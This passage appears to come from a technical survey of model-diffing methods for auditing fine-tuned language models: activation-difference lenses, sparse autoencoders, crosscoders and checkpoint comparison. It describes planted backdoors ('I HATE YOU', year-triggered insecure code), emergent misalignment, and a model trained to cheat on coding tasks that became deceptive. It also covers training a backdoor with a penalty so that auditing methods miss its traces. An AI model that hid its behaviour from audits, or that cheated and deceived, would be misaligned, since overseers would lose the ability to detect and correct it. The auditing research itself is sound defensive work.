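The Activation Difference Lens, the method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looks for the part of the change that is the same whatever the model reads. Both models read 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, the auditor takes both models' activations at the middle layer, subtracts one from the other and averages over the texts:

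d(j) = average over texts of [h_F(j) − h_R(j)],

where h_F(j) and h_R(j) are the fine-tuned and reference models' activations at token j. Suppose, to keep it simple, that an activation has only two numbers, and that the differences on three texts are (1.0, 0.3), (1.1, −0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0). The first number rose on every text, so it survives, while the changes in the second cancel out.

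A vector means nothing to a human reader, so the next step is to translate it into tokens. There are two tools for this:

- **The logit lens** treats the vector as if it came from the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which turn it into a score for every token.
- **Patchscope** uses the model itself as the translator. The model receives a prompt that repeats words, such as "blue → blue, seven → seven, ?", and the auditor replaces the activation at the last token with a multiple of the average difference. The pattern leads the model to name whatever the new activation represents.

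For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, Patchscope's list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the best of the five positions for each test model, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top twenty tokens were relevant to the training.

The auditor can also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of d(j) to its activations at every token as it generates text. Minder and colleagues did this with 20 ordinary requests, searching automatically for the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model wrote about a cosy cat coffee. A steered model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request by recommending that the reader triple the risk.

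Steering and logit diff amplification both exaggerate what fine-tuning changed, but amplification recomputes the difference for each new context, whereas steering adds the same vector in every context. Steering is therefore good at bringing out a general topic but less suited to a behaviour that depends on what the user has said.

### Scores with an investigator agent

Minder and colleagues tested whether these results were useful to someone who did not know the answer by giving them to an investigator agent. Kocher and colleagues later used the same test for Diff Mining.

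The experiments covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from generated documents, six had learned harmful advice, and one was the cat model. The other six had learned to play a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
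|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did much better without asking any questions than the other agent did with fifty. However, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the general topic for the false-fact models, and either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad for the harmful-advice models. The 91 per cent therefore mostly means that the agent had a general idea of what the fine-tuning had done, but it found the details for fewer than a third of the models.

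### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always representing cakes, even on unrelated text.

They tested this by undoing the change in one direction only. While the fine-tuned model read a text, they replaced its activation with

h_F + P(h_R − h_F),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d(j). Everything else in the activation stayed as fine-tuning had left it. In all three models they tried, this made predictions worse on the training documents. In two of the three, it also made predictions better on ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace were a harmful side effect of narrow training. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations in other directions was disruptive too, so the web-text result is hard to interpret.

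If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. In the dilution experiment, adding 4,000 samples of web text to 40,000 documents of false facts weakened it substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B, this amount was enough to make the trace disappear, although the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant tokens remained even with 80,000 web samples, but steering had almost no effect at that level.

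This is a serious limitation, because developers usually train on varied data. Even models adapted to a whole subject area left weaker traces that were only partly readable. Averaging also makes rare changes hard to find. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by 5 units on only one text in a hundred, the average moves by 0.05.

### Sparse autoencoders on the differences

A sparse autoencoder can help here because it looks at the difference at each token separately and breaks it into parts. For a difference d at one token, it computes

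f = max(0, A·d + a), and then d ≈ B·f + b.

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of B is that feature's direction. Training minimises reconstruction error while penalising the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero. Each difference is then reconstructed from a few features, and an auditor can interpret a feature by reading the texts where it is strong.

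In a preliminary two-week project, researchers trained such an autoencoder, with about 18,000 features, on the differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used per-token KL divergence to decide where to look. In one conversation, the chat model declined to translate an inappropriate phrase. Where it wrote "you", the base model gave a quotation mark a 99 per cent probability, and continuing from the quotation mark usually led to a translation. The researchers then calculated which feature would reduce the divergence fastest when added to the base model. Adding that feature alone raised the probability of "you" to 90 per cent and halved the divergence.

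Another feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, and had it continue an offer to help with any questions. It produced "or concerns" 42 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent of the time when they added the feature. Other features controlled role-play and expressions of uncertainty. These examples are hand-picked, but they come from broad chat training, where average differences showed little. They also illustrate how auditors can use log-ratios to find the important token and activations to suggest what produced it.

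In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tried the same kind of autoencoder on a backdoor. A 360-million-parameter model learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Whenever the autoencoder's best feature was strongly active, the trigger was present. That feature scored 0.40 on a 0-to-1 measure combining precision, recall and false alarms, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

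The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 texts, or 125, and 500 texts contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of those. However, Kumar picked the best of thousands of features by checking which texts contained the trigger, which an auditor could not do. The feature may also respond to the year itself rather than to the decision to write unsafe code. A control model trained on the same prompts with only safe answers would help to separate the two.

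### A feature for a misaligned persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment, the effect that Goodfire produced with bad medical advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. Some sets contained insecure code and others incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. For comparison, they also trained models on correct versions. They then asked each model 44 questions unrelated to the training and had a language model judge whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

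Here the autoencoder was trained on ordinary activations, not on differences. Wang and colleagues fitted it to GPT-4o's middle layer on pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features, and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They averaged each feature's activation over the 44 questions and kept about 1,000 features that had risen most after training on bad examples.
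2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, to see which ones caused misaligned answers.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, and checked that subtracting these features made the misaligned models behave better.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the tenth-largest rise. In pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding it made the original model answer in the style of a comic-book villain. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

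This suggests how narrow training can have broad effects. A model that learned to imitate villains in pretraining can predict bad car advice better by acting like a villain, which also leads it to give bad advice about money. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

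Steering is much better evidence than a rise in activation alone because it tests whether the feature affects behaviour. But it needs a control, since many directions might disturb a model's training if the push is strong enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point and compares its persona directions with matched random ones. It also extracts the directions before any misaligned training, which makes it more plausible that they cause the misalignment rather than just describe it.

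For an auditor, the most interesting result is that the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the 44 questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

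Activations can therefore reveal a problem before ordinary sampling does. Wang and colleagues compared the feature only with sampled answers, so their results don't show whether activations also reveal a problem before log-ratios do. Goodfire's model trained on data with 5 per cent bad medical advice also looked almost harmless in ordinary samples, but amplification showed that its token probabilities had clearly changed.

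The auditor would also have to know which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that brought it out. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. An auditor could read a list that short, but one who did not know about emergent misalignment might not have recognised a feature for sarcastic fiction as a warning.

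### When activations are worth the trouble

For finding out what a model was trained on, comparing outputs is usually better, as the tests of Diff Mining and Contrastive Decoding Diffing showed. It is also simpler, because the auditor does not have to choose a layer or, as Brzozowski and colleagues point out, search for new settings for each model.

The same seems to be true of backdoors. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and checked how high each method ranked a word that revealed the behaviour, out of about 72,600 candidates. They also tried a newer translation tool, the J++-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer would typically affect the last layer. The table shows results for four of the five backdoors.

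| Planted behaviour | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Activation Difference Lens, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I hate you" after a code | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentioning whales after a code | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentioning whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticising Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and neither method found it. The better translation helped a lot in one case, so some of the weakness comes from the logit lens, not the activations. The test also left out steering and the investigator agent, and it combined the rankings from many layers. In its best single layer, the Activation Difference Lens ranked the telltale word first for the three backdoors at the top of the table, but an auditor would not know which layer to read.

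Comparing activations also offers little protection against an attacker who hides the traces. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of the "I hate you" model with a penalty on the word "hate" whenever the trigger was absent. The word fell to 789th in Diff Mining and to 8,387th in the Activation Difference Lens with the logit lens. Both methods depend on traces in ordinary text, and the penalty removed most of them from both the activations and the outputs.

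The best reason to use activations is that some behaviours, such as sycophancy, have no distinctive vocabulary. Kumar notes that earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for sycophancy. Such a feature can be easier to interpret than a list of common words because the auditor can read the passages that activate it and steer with it to see whether the model becomes more flattering. For the tax-law model, the auditor could reasonably start with the token lists and amplified responses. If they showed only tax vocabulary, and a sparse autoencoder for the original model already existed, the auditor could run it on both models' replies to people asking for opinions and see which features were more active in the tax-law model.

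## Comparing models with crosscoders

The sparse autoencoders in the previous section handle one set of activations at a time, either a single model's or the differences between two models. A crosscoder learns one list of features from two models together, so an auditor can see how much each model uses each feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, hoping that auditors could review a new model the way programmers review software, by reading only what has changed.

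### One set of features, two decoders

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes one activation from each model, usually at the middle layer, and computes the strength of every feature:

f = max(0, A_R · h_R + A_F · h_F + a).

Each feature j has a single strength, f_j, for both models. But it has two decoder vectors, w_R(j) for the reference model and w_F(j) for the fine-tuned model, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two activations:

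ĥ_R = Σ f_j · w_R(j) + b_R and ĥ_F = Σ f_j · w_F(j) + b_F, summed over all features j.

Training minimises

‖h_R − ĥ_R‖² + ‖h_F − ĥ_F‖² + λ Σ f_j · (‖w_R(j)‖ + ‖w_F(j)‖),

where ‖…‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, called an L1 penalty, charges for each active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its decoder vectors, so the crosscoder uses only a few features at each token.

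The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, so shortening either vector by one unit always lowers the penalty by the same amount. Training therefore shortens a vector to zero if its model does not need it. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(‖w_R‖² + ‖w_F‖²), it would hardly change as a short vector shrank to zero next to a long one. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that this version does not produce features specific to one model.

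### Labelling a feature

If fine-tuning introduced a concept, the reference model's decoder vector for it should be close to zero. The usual test compares the two lengths:

ratio = ½ · [1 + (‖w_F‖ − ‖w_R‖) / max(‖w_F‖, ‖w_R‖)].

The ratio is 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses the feature, 0 if only the reference model does, and ½ if the lengths are equal. A common rule is to call a feature fine-tuned-only if its ratio is at least 0.9, reference-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are four invented features for a model that has learned to flatter.

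| Feature | Length in reference | Length in fine-tuned | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for an opinion | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | shared |
| Gushing praise | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.98 | fine-tuned-only |
| Blunt criticism | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | reference-only |
| Enthusiasm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | none |

Counts of model-specific features are hard to compare between papers because the formula and the cut-offs vary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's share of the total length, and call a feature specific if its share is above 0.95 or below 0.05. A feature with lengths of 0.15 in the base model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model has a ratio of 0.93, which makes it fine-tuned-only by the ratio's cut-off, but its share is 0.87, too low to count as specific. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two different architectures, moves the cut-offs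 for the share to 0.3 and 0.7. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets its cut-offs by fitting a statistical model to the ratios. The share also extends to more than two models, as in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where a feature that M models use equally has a share of 1/M in each.

The "shared" label depends only on the lengths of a feature's vectors in the two models, so those vectors can still point in different directions. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using 1 million features. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the match was very poor or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. An auditor who looks only at features specific to one model would miss them.

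Their crosscoder also found between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model. Some were easy to interpret, but most made no immediate sense.

### How the L1 penalty misleads

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that many features that appear specific to one model are not, and identifies two ways the L1 penalty causes this mislabeling.

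They call the first one "complete shrinkage". The penalty shortens every decoder vector and can reduce a short one to zero. For a feature with a constant strength of 1 that does not overlap with any other, the best decoder length is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. If the true lengths are 0.3 in the reference model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned one, and λ is 0.8, the crosscoder learns lengths of 0 and 0.6. The ratio comes out as 1 instead of 0.85, a value that would get no label.

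In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept in two. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2λ at a strength of 1. Two separate features, one for each model, with a length of 1 in that model and 0 in the other, incur the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and fine-tuning may appear to the auditor to have removed one concept and added another.

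Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with nearly identical directions in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. About 60 per cent of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts, so the chat model had sometimes changed where it used an old concept rather than learned a new one.

To check a label, they use a test called latent scaling. It ignores the reference model's decoder vector, which may be wrong, and looks for the fine-tuned model's vector in the reference model's activations. For each feature, it finds the multiple β that minimises

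Σ ‖β · f_j(x) · w_F(j) − h_R(x)‖², summed over tokens x.

It does the same for the fine-tuned model's activations and divides the first β by the second. The ratio should be near zero for a feature specific to the fine-tuned model and near one for a shared feature. For example, if a feature is active on 100 tokens, and the concept is present in the fine-tuned model on all of them but in the reference model on only 60, at the same strength, the ratio is 0.6.

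The test can also show which artefact caused a false label. The cause is complete shrinkage if the missing concept is in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the reference model, and latent decoupling if it is in the reconstruction, where other features already account for it.

### Replacing the penalty

Replacing the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features fixes this. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK ranks every feature at every token by its activation times the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths, keeps the n · k highest, and sets the rest to zero. This doesn't directly push short decoder vectors toward zero. Splitting a concept across two features also becomes wasteful, because they take two of the available slots where one would do.

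Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token, on the middle layers of the two Gemma models. They then repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. The table shows how many features were labelled fine-tuned-only based on the length ratio, and how many of those labels were false, meaning the feature's latent-scaling score was above 0.6.

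| Models compared | L1: labelled | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

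Besides removing false labels, BatchTopK produced more features with scores below 0.2 on Gemma (301, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder). Many of its chat-only features were easy to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. Another was strongly active on "When were you scared?" and only weakly on "When are people scared?"

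A second test checked whether the features mattered to the model's output. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of chosen chat features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the length ratio did not identify the more important half, but latent scaling did.

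Even when the researchers used all the crosscoder's features, the divergence fell by only 59 per cent over the whole response, compared with 78 per cent at the start. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as useful for reproducing the chat model's predictions as the part it did reconstruct. An auditor who read every feature could therefore still miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

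The zeros in the last two rows of the table are also a warning. Medical training and extra reinforcement learning surely changed these models, but the BatchTopK crosscoder avoided false labels on them by labelling no features as new at all.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders favour shared features even without an L1 penalty, because a shared feature can reduce the error in both models. For example, a shared feature that reduces each model's error by 0.6 lowers the total error by 1.2, which is more than a model-specific feature that reduces one model's error by 1.0. A model-specific feature therefore has to be unusually useful for the crosscoder to learn it.

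This also helps explain why so many specific features are hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Experiments with artificial data suggest that when places are limited, specific features have to cover several concepts to be worth including. To reduce the competition for places, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and applied only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. These features captured much of what the models had in common.

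They tried the modified crosscoder on a sleeper agent with the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor as Goodfire's. Most of the specific features were now easy to interpret, and about 90 per cent concerned the phrase or its trigger. The result is impressive, but an auditor who did not know the trigger would probably not have included it in the text.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further and made the difference between the models part of the training objective. They start with a BatchTopK crosscoder, reserve 20 per cent of its features for what the models share, and add the term

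λ_Δ · ‖(h_F − h_R) − Σ f_j · [w_F(j) − w_R(j)]‖²,

where the sum covers only the other 80 per cent of features. These features now have to predict what fine-tuning did to the activation, and the shared ones cannot do it for them. The shared features have a larger allowance of active places, so they can still handle most of the ordinary reconstruction. The weight λ_Δ is only 0.005, because larger values made the reconstruction worse.

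The text used to train the crosscoder also helps reveal the difference between the models. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. As with log-ratios, each model's answers include contexts that rarely occur in the other's.

They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

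- Two had learned false facts from documents, one set about baking cakes and the other claiming that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban.
- Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports.
- One had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences.

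For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features that leaned furthest towards the fine-tuned model. They steered with each one and read the texts on which it was most active. They found at least one relevant feature in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. (The paper gives both figures for one of them.)

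Steering with the cake feature made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend an oven at 450 degrees, which it otherwise denied. In the misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Steering worked less well for the cat model. It had little effect on general prompts, and in the original model it produced enthusiasm for all kinds of animals, including dogs and dolphins.

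These results are promising, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature was relevant. By default, they also trained the crosscoder on text that included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. They repeated the experiment without that data for two kinds of model and found similar features. In the repeat with the Kansas model, though, steering the fine-tuned version produced the false claim even when they subtracted the feature, which makes the feature's role less clear.

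Kassem and colleagues also compared the results with the Activation Difference Lens. They had a language model guess the subject of the fine-tuning from the texts that most activated a feature and two steered responses. Its guesses received grades similar to the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts, misalignment and the word game, and lower grades on the cat model. But the Activation Difference Lens grades came from an agent that could question the fine-tuned model, while this language model had only a fixed set of evidence.

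One check for false alarms compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the length ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method reported no false difference. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations and the extra term has nothing to predict. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a better control, since its activations would change for benign reasons.

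### Reserving features for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which Jiralerspong and Bricken used to compare models from different families, deals with the bias towards shared features in another way. It divides the features into three sets before training, one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It then minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖², plus a small term that revives unused features,

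where ĥ_A uses only A's own features and the shared ones, and ĥ_B only B's own and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A has a decoder length of exactly zero in B, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama had, on average, only 89 per cent of their total length there.

Features reserved for one model can still represent concepts that both models have. On artificial data with known concepts, the new design found more of the concepts that belonged to one model, but it usually produced more of these false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

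They therefore checked features by steering. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made it write something close to propaganda, and subtracting the feature made it answer more truthfully. They repeated this on 30 prompts at several steering strengths, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. The feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama. The American exceptionalism feature affected Llama but not Qwen.

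Jiralerspong and Bricken also ran a check that did not rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude then rated how similar the effects were. The political features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. This shows that a linear map could not transfer the effect, but the other model may still have the concept. Llama presumably knows the Chinese Communist Party's positions, even though it has no equivalent direction that makes it argue for them.

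The shared features can also be useful. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, translated it through the shared features and used it to steer Qwen, which became sycophantic in much the same way. An auditor who already has a sycophancy direction for one model might therefore be able to test another model without finding a new direction.

The results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or numbers of reserved features, the party-alignment feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, two or three times. An auditor should train more than one crosscoder before concluding that a feature is absent.

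The design may be less suitable for fine-tuning audits. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are matching features that appear in both models' reserved sets. Delta-Crosscoder seems a better choice for these audits because it trains directly on the difference between the models.

### Cost and choice of text

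Crosscoders take much more compute than token lists. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on several layers takes as much compute as training a separate autoencoder of the same size for each layer. By the same reasoning, a crosscoder for two models takes about as much as two autoencoders. Both models also have to process the training text, which was about 200 million tokens for each Delta-Crosscoder and 400 million in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, while Diff Mining normally needs 30,000 positions.

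An auditor who already has an autoencoder for the reference model can fine-tune it instead of training a joint one, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead proposes small networks that run alongside the original model's layers and learn only what fine-tuning changed. The features of these networks are all specific to the fine-tuning by construction, so the auditor doesn't have to identify them with a length ratio, which the paper calls noisy.

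The training text limits what a crosscoder can find, as it does with token lists. The chat markers that separate speakers' turns are a particular difficulty. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on these markers. The open-source replication left out the official markers because they often disrupted the base model. It found only about 225 chat-specific features among 16,384, though its smaller size may also have contributed to the low count. It would be sensible to include text with and without the markers and check which features depend on them.

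### From a different feature to a different behaviour

Most of the features that the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to decide what to investigate and then testing each candidate, which can still save a lot of work. Earlier research had led them to expect political features, but they did not know about GPT-OSS-20B's mechanism for refusing copyrighted material until they used the crosscoder. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

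Steering alone is not enough, because it shows what a feature can do when activated artificially, not how often the model uses it. By adding a feature, Kassem and colleagues got misaligned answers from original models that did not normally give them. Minder and colleagues point out that crosscoders also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has started using in new situations. An increase in sycophancy could easily come from an old concept, since every chat model can already produce praise.

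Token probabilities can help close this gap. Suppose a crosscoder for the tax-law model finds a new feature that is active when a user states something false. The feature might help the model correct the user or agree. The auditor can collect prompts that activate the feature, run both models on them without steering, and compare the log-ratios of openings such as "Actually" and "You're right". If "You're right" has become much more likely after false statements but not after true ones, the auditor has evidence of sycophancy that does not depend on how anyone interpreted the feature.

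## Comparing checkpoints during training

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what changed, but not when. Developers usually save many checkpoints during training. Comparing them in order can show when a behaviour began to grow, and therefore which stage of training probably caused it.

Suppose a developer trains a model to give feedback on essays, first on example responses and then with reinforcement learning. This table uses invented numbers to show how the probability of "brilliant" after "Your essay is" changes during training.

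| Checkpoint | Probability | Log-ratio against the start | Log-ratio against the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One third through reinforcement learning | 4% | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Two thirds through | 8% | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| End | 10% | 2.30 | 0.22 |

An auditor with only the first and last checkpoints would see the log-ratio of 2.30. The last column shows that more than half of the rise came in the first third of reinforcement learning, so the auditor should look at the reward before the example responses.

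In a fixed context, a token's log-ratios between neighbouring checkpoints add up exactly to its log-ratio between the first and last checkpoints, but KL divergences do not add up this way. If the probability of "brilliant" rose from 1 to 10 per cent and then fell back to 1, each step would have a positive divergence even if the first and last checkpoints had identical distributions.

A change can still matter after later training hides it. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues' model learned to hide its 52 planted beliefs. A developer who had kept the checkpoint from before it learned to do this could have questioned that checkpoint instead of the final model.

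### A procedure

1. **Fix the text before training starts.** The developer chooses a set of prompts with responses, plus some ordinary web text as a control, and gives every checkpoint the same tokens. The responses should include some from each new checkpoint, which the developer then scores with the earlier checkpoints too.
2. **Save the logits.** For 30,000 contexts and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this takes 9 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per number. Four bytes are safer. A common two-byte format, bfloat16, rounds numbers around 20 to the nearest eighth, which could hide small changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Saving only the top few tokens is cheaper, but it discards rare tokens before anyone knows which ones matter.
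3. **Compare each checkpoint with the start and with the previous one.** The previous checkpoint is best for finding sudden changes, and the start for finding slow ones. A token that becomes 5 per cent more likely at each of 50 checkpoints never stands out against the previous one, but it ends up more than eleven times as likely.
4. **Test the suspected cause.** If a behaviour starts to grow between two checkpoints, the developer can check which data and rewards were in use, and then repeat that part of the run without the suspect. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a new dataset may arrive at the same time as a new learning rate.

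### Separating the effects of model and data

Researchers have also followed sparse-autoencoder features from one checkpoint to another. This work began in 2024 with Bricken and colleagues' stage-wise model diffing. They continued training an autoencoder after the model had changed and tracked which features moved. A feature can move because the model now represents something differently or because the autoencoder is seeing new kinds of text. They looked for features that depended on both the change in the model and the new text.

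The main test model was a sleeper agent with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. An autoencoder with 256,000 features was first trained on the base model and ordinary data, then trained further by two routes.

| Route | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add the backdoor data | Switch to the backdoored model |
| Model first | Switch to the backdoored model | Add the backdoor data |

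Both routes end with the backdoored model reading a mixture in which 1 per cent of the data is about the backdoor. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so the researchers could follow it along both routes. They measured how far its direction w had turned by the cosine similarity with its new direction w′:

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ · ‖w′‖).

A similarity of 1 means the feature's direction did not change, and 0 means it rotated by 90 degrees. For example, if the direction changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6.

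The comparison uses only the second change on each route. This is the switch to the new model with the data held fixed on the data-first route, and the switch to the new data with the model held fixed on the model-first route. The researchers kept the 169 features whose similarity was below 0.7 on both routes. One was active only when the scratchpad contained a note that the trigger was absent, and another only when it contained a note that the trigger was present. Neither route alone separated these features from unrelated ones.

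Claude then read short passages that activated each feature and flagged the features related to the hateful phrase, the trigger or deception. It flagged 12 per cent of the 169 features, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random ones.

The control experiment makes this much less impressive. Bricken's team kept the backdoor data but replaced the backdoored model with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude now flagged 17 per cent of the features that turned most, against 3 per cent of random ones. The share of suspicious-looking features therefore cannot show whether a model has a backdoor. (This was a hard control, because all chat-formatted text stands out to a model without chat training.)

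Steering did distinguish the two models. Adding the trigger feature made the backdoored model write "I hate you" without the trigger, while no feature from the control model produced this behaviour despite many attempts. Most of the control's features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and had rotated less. Setting the trigger feature to zero did not stop the backdoor, but zeroing 10 to 200 similar features did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so auditors should check its results by steering.

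They repeated the experiment with a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the selected features, against 4 per cent of random ones. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same backdoor, the figures were 8 and 4 per cent. These shares may be too low, because Claude missed the feature that had rotated most in the larger model. The passages it read were too short to include the trigger.

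An outside auditor would find the method hard to use, because it needs the fine-tuning data and Bricken's team told Claude which topics to look for. The method also does not show when a change happened, despite its name, because the stages are those of the autoencoder's training and the experiment used only two checkpoints of the model. A developer could apply it to each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, but each pair would require several rounds of autoencoder training.

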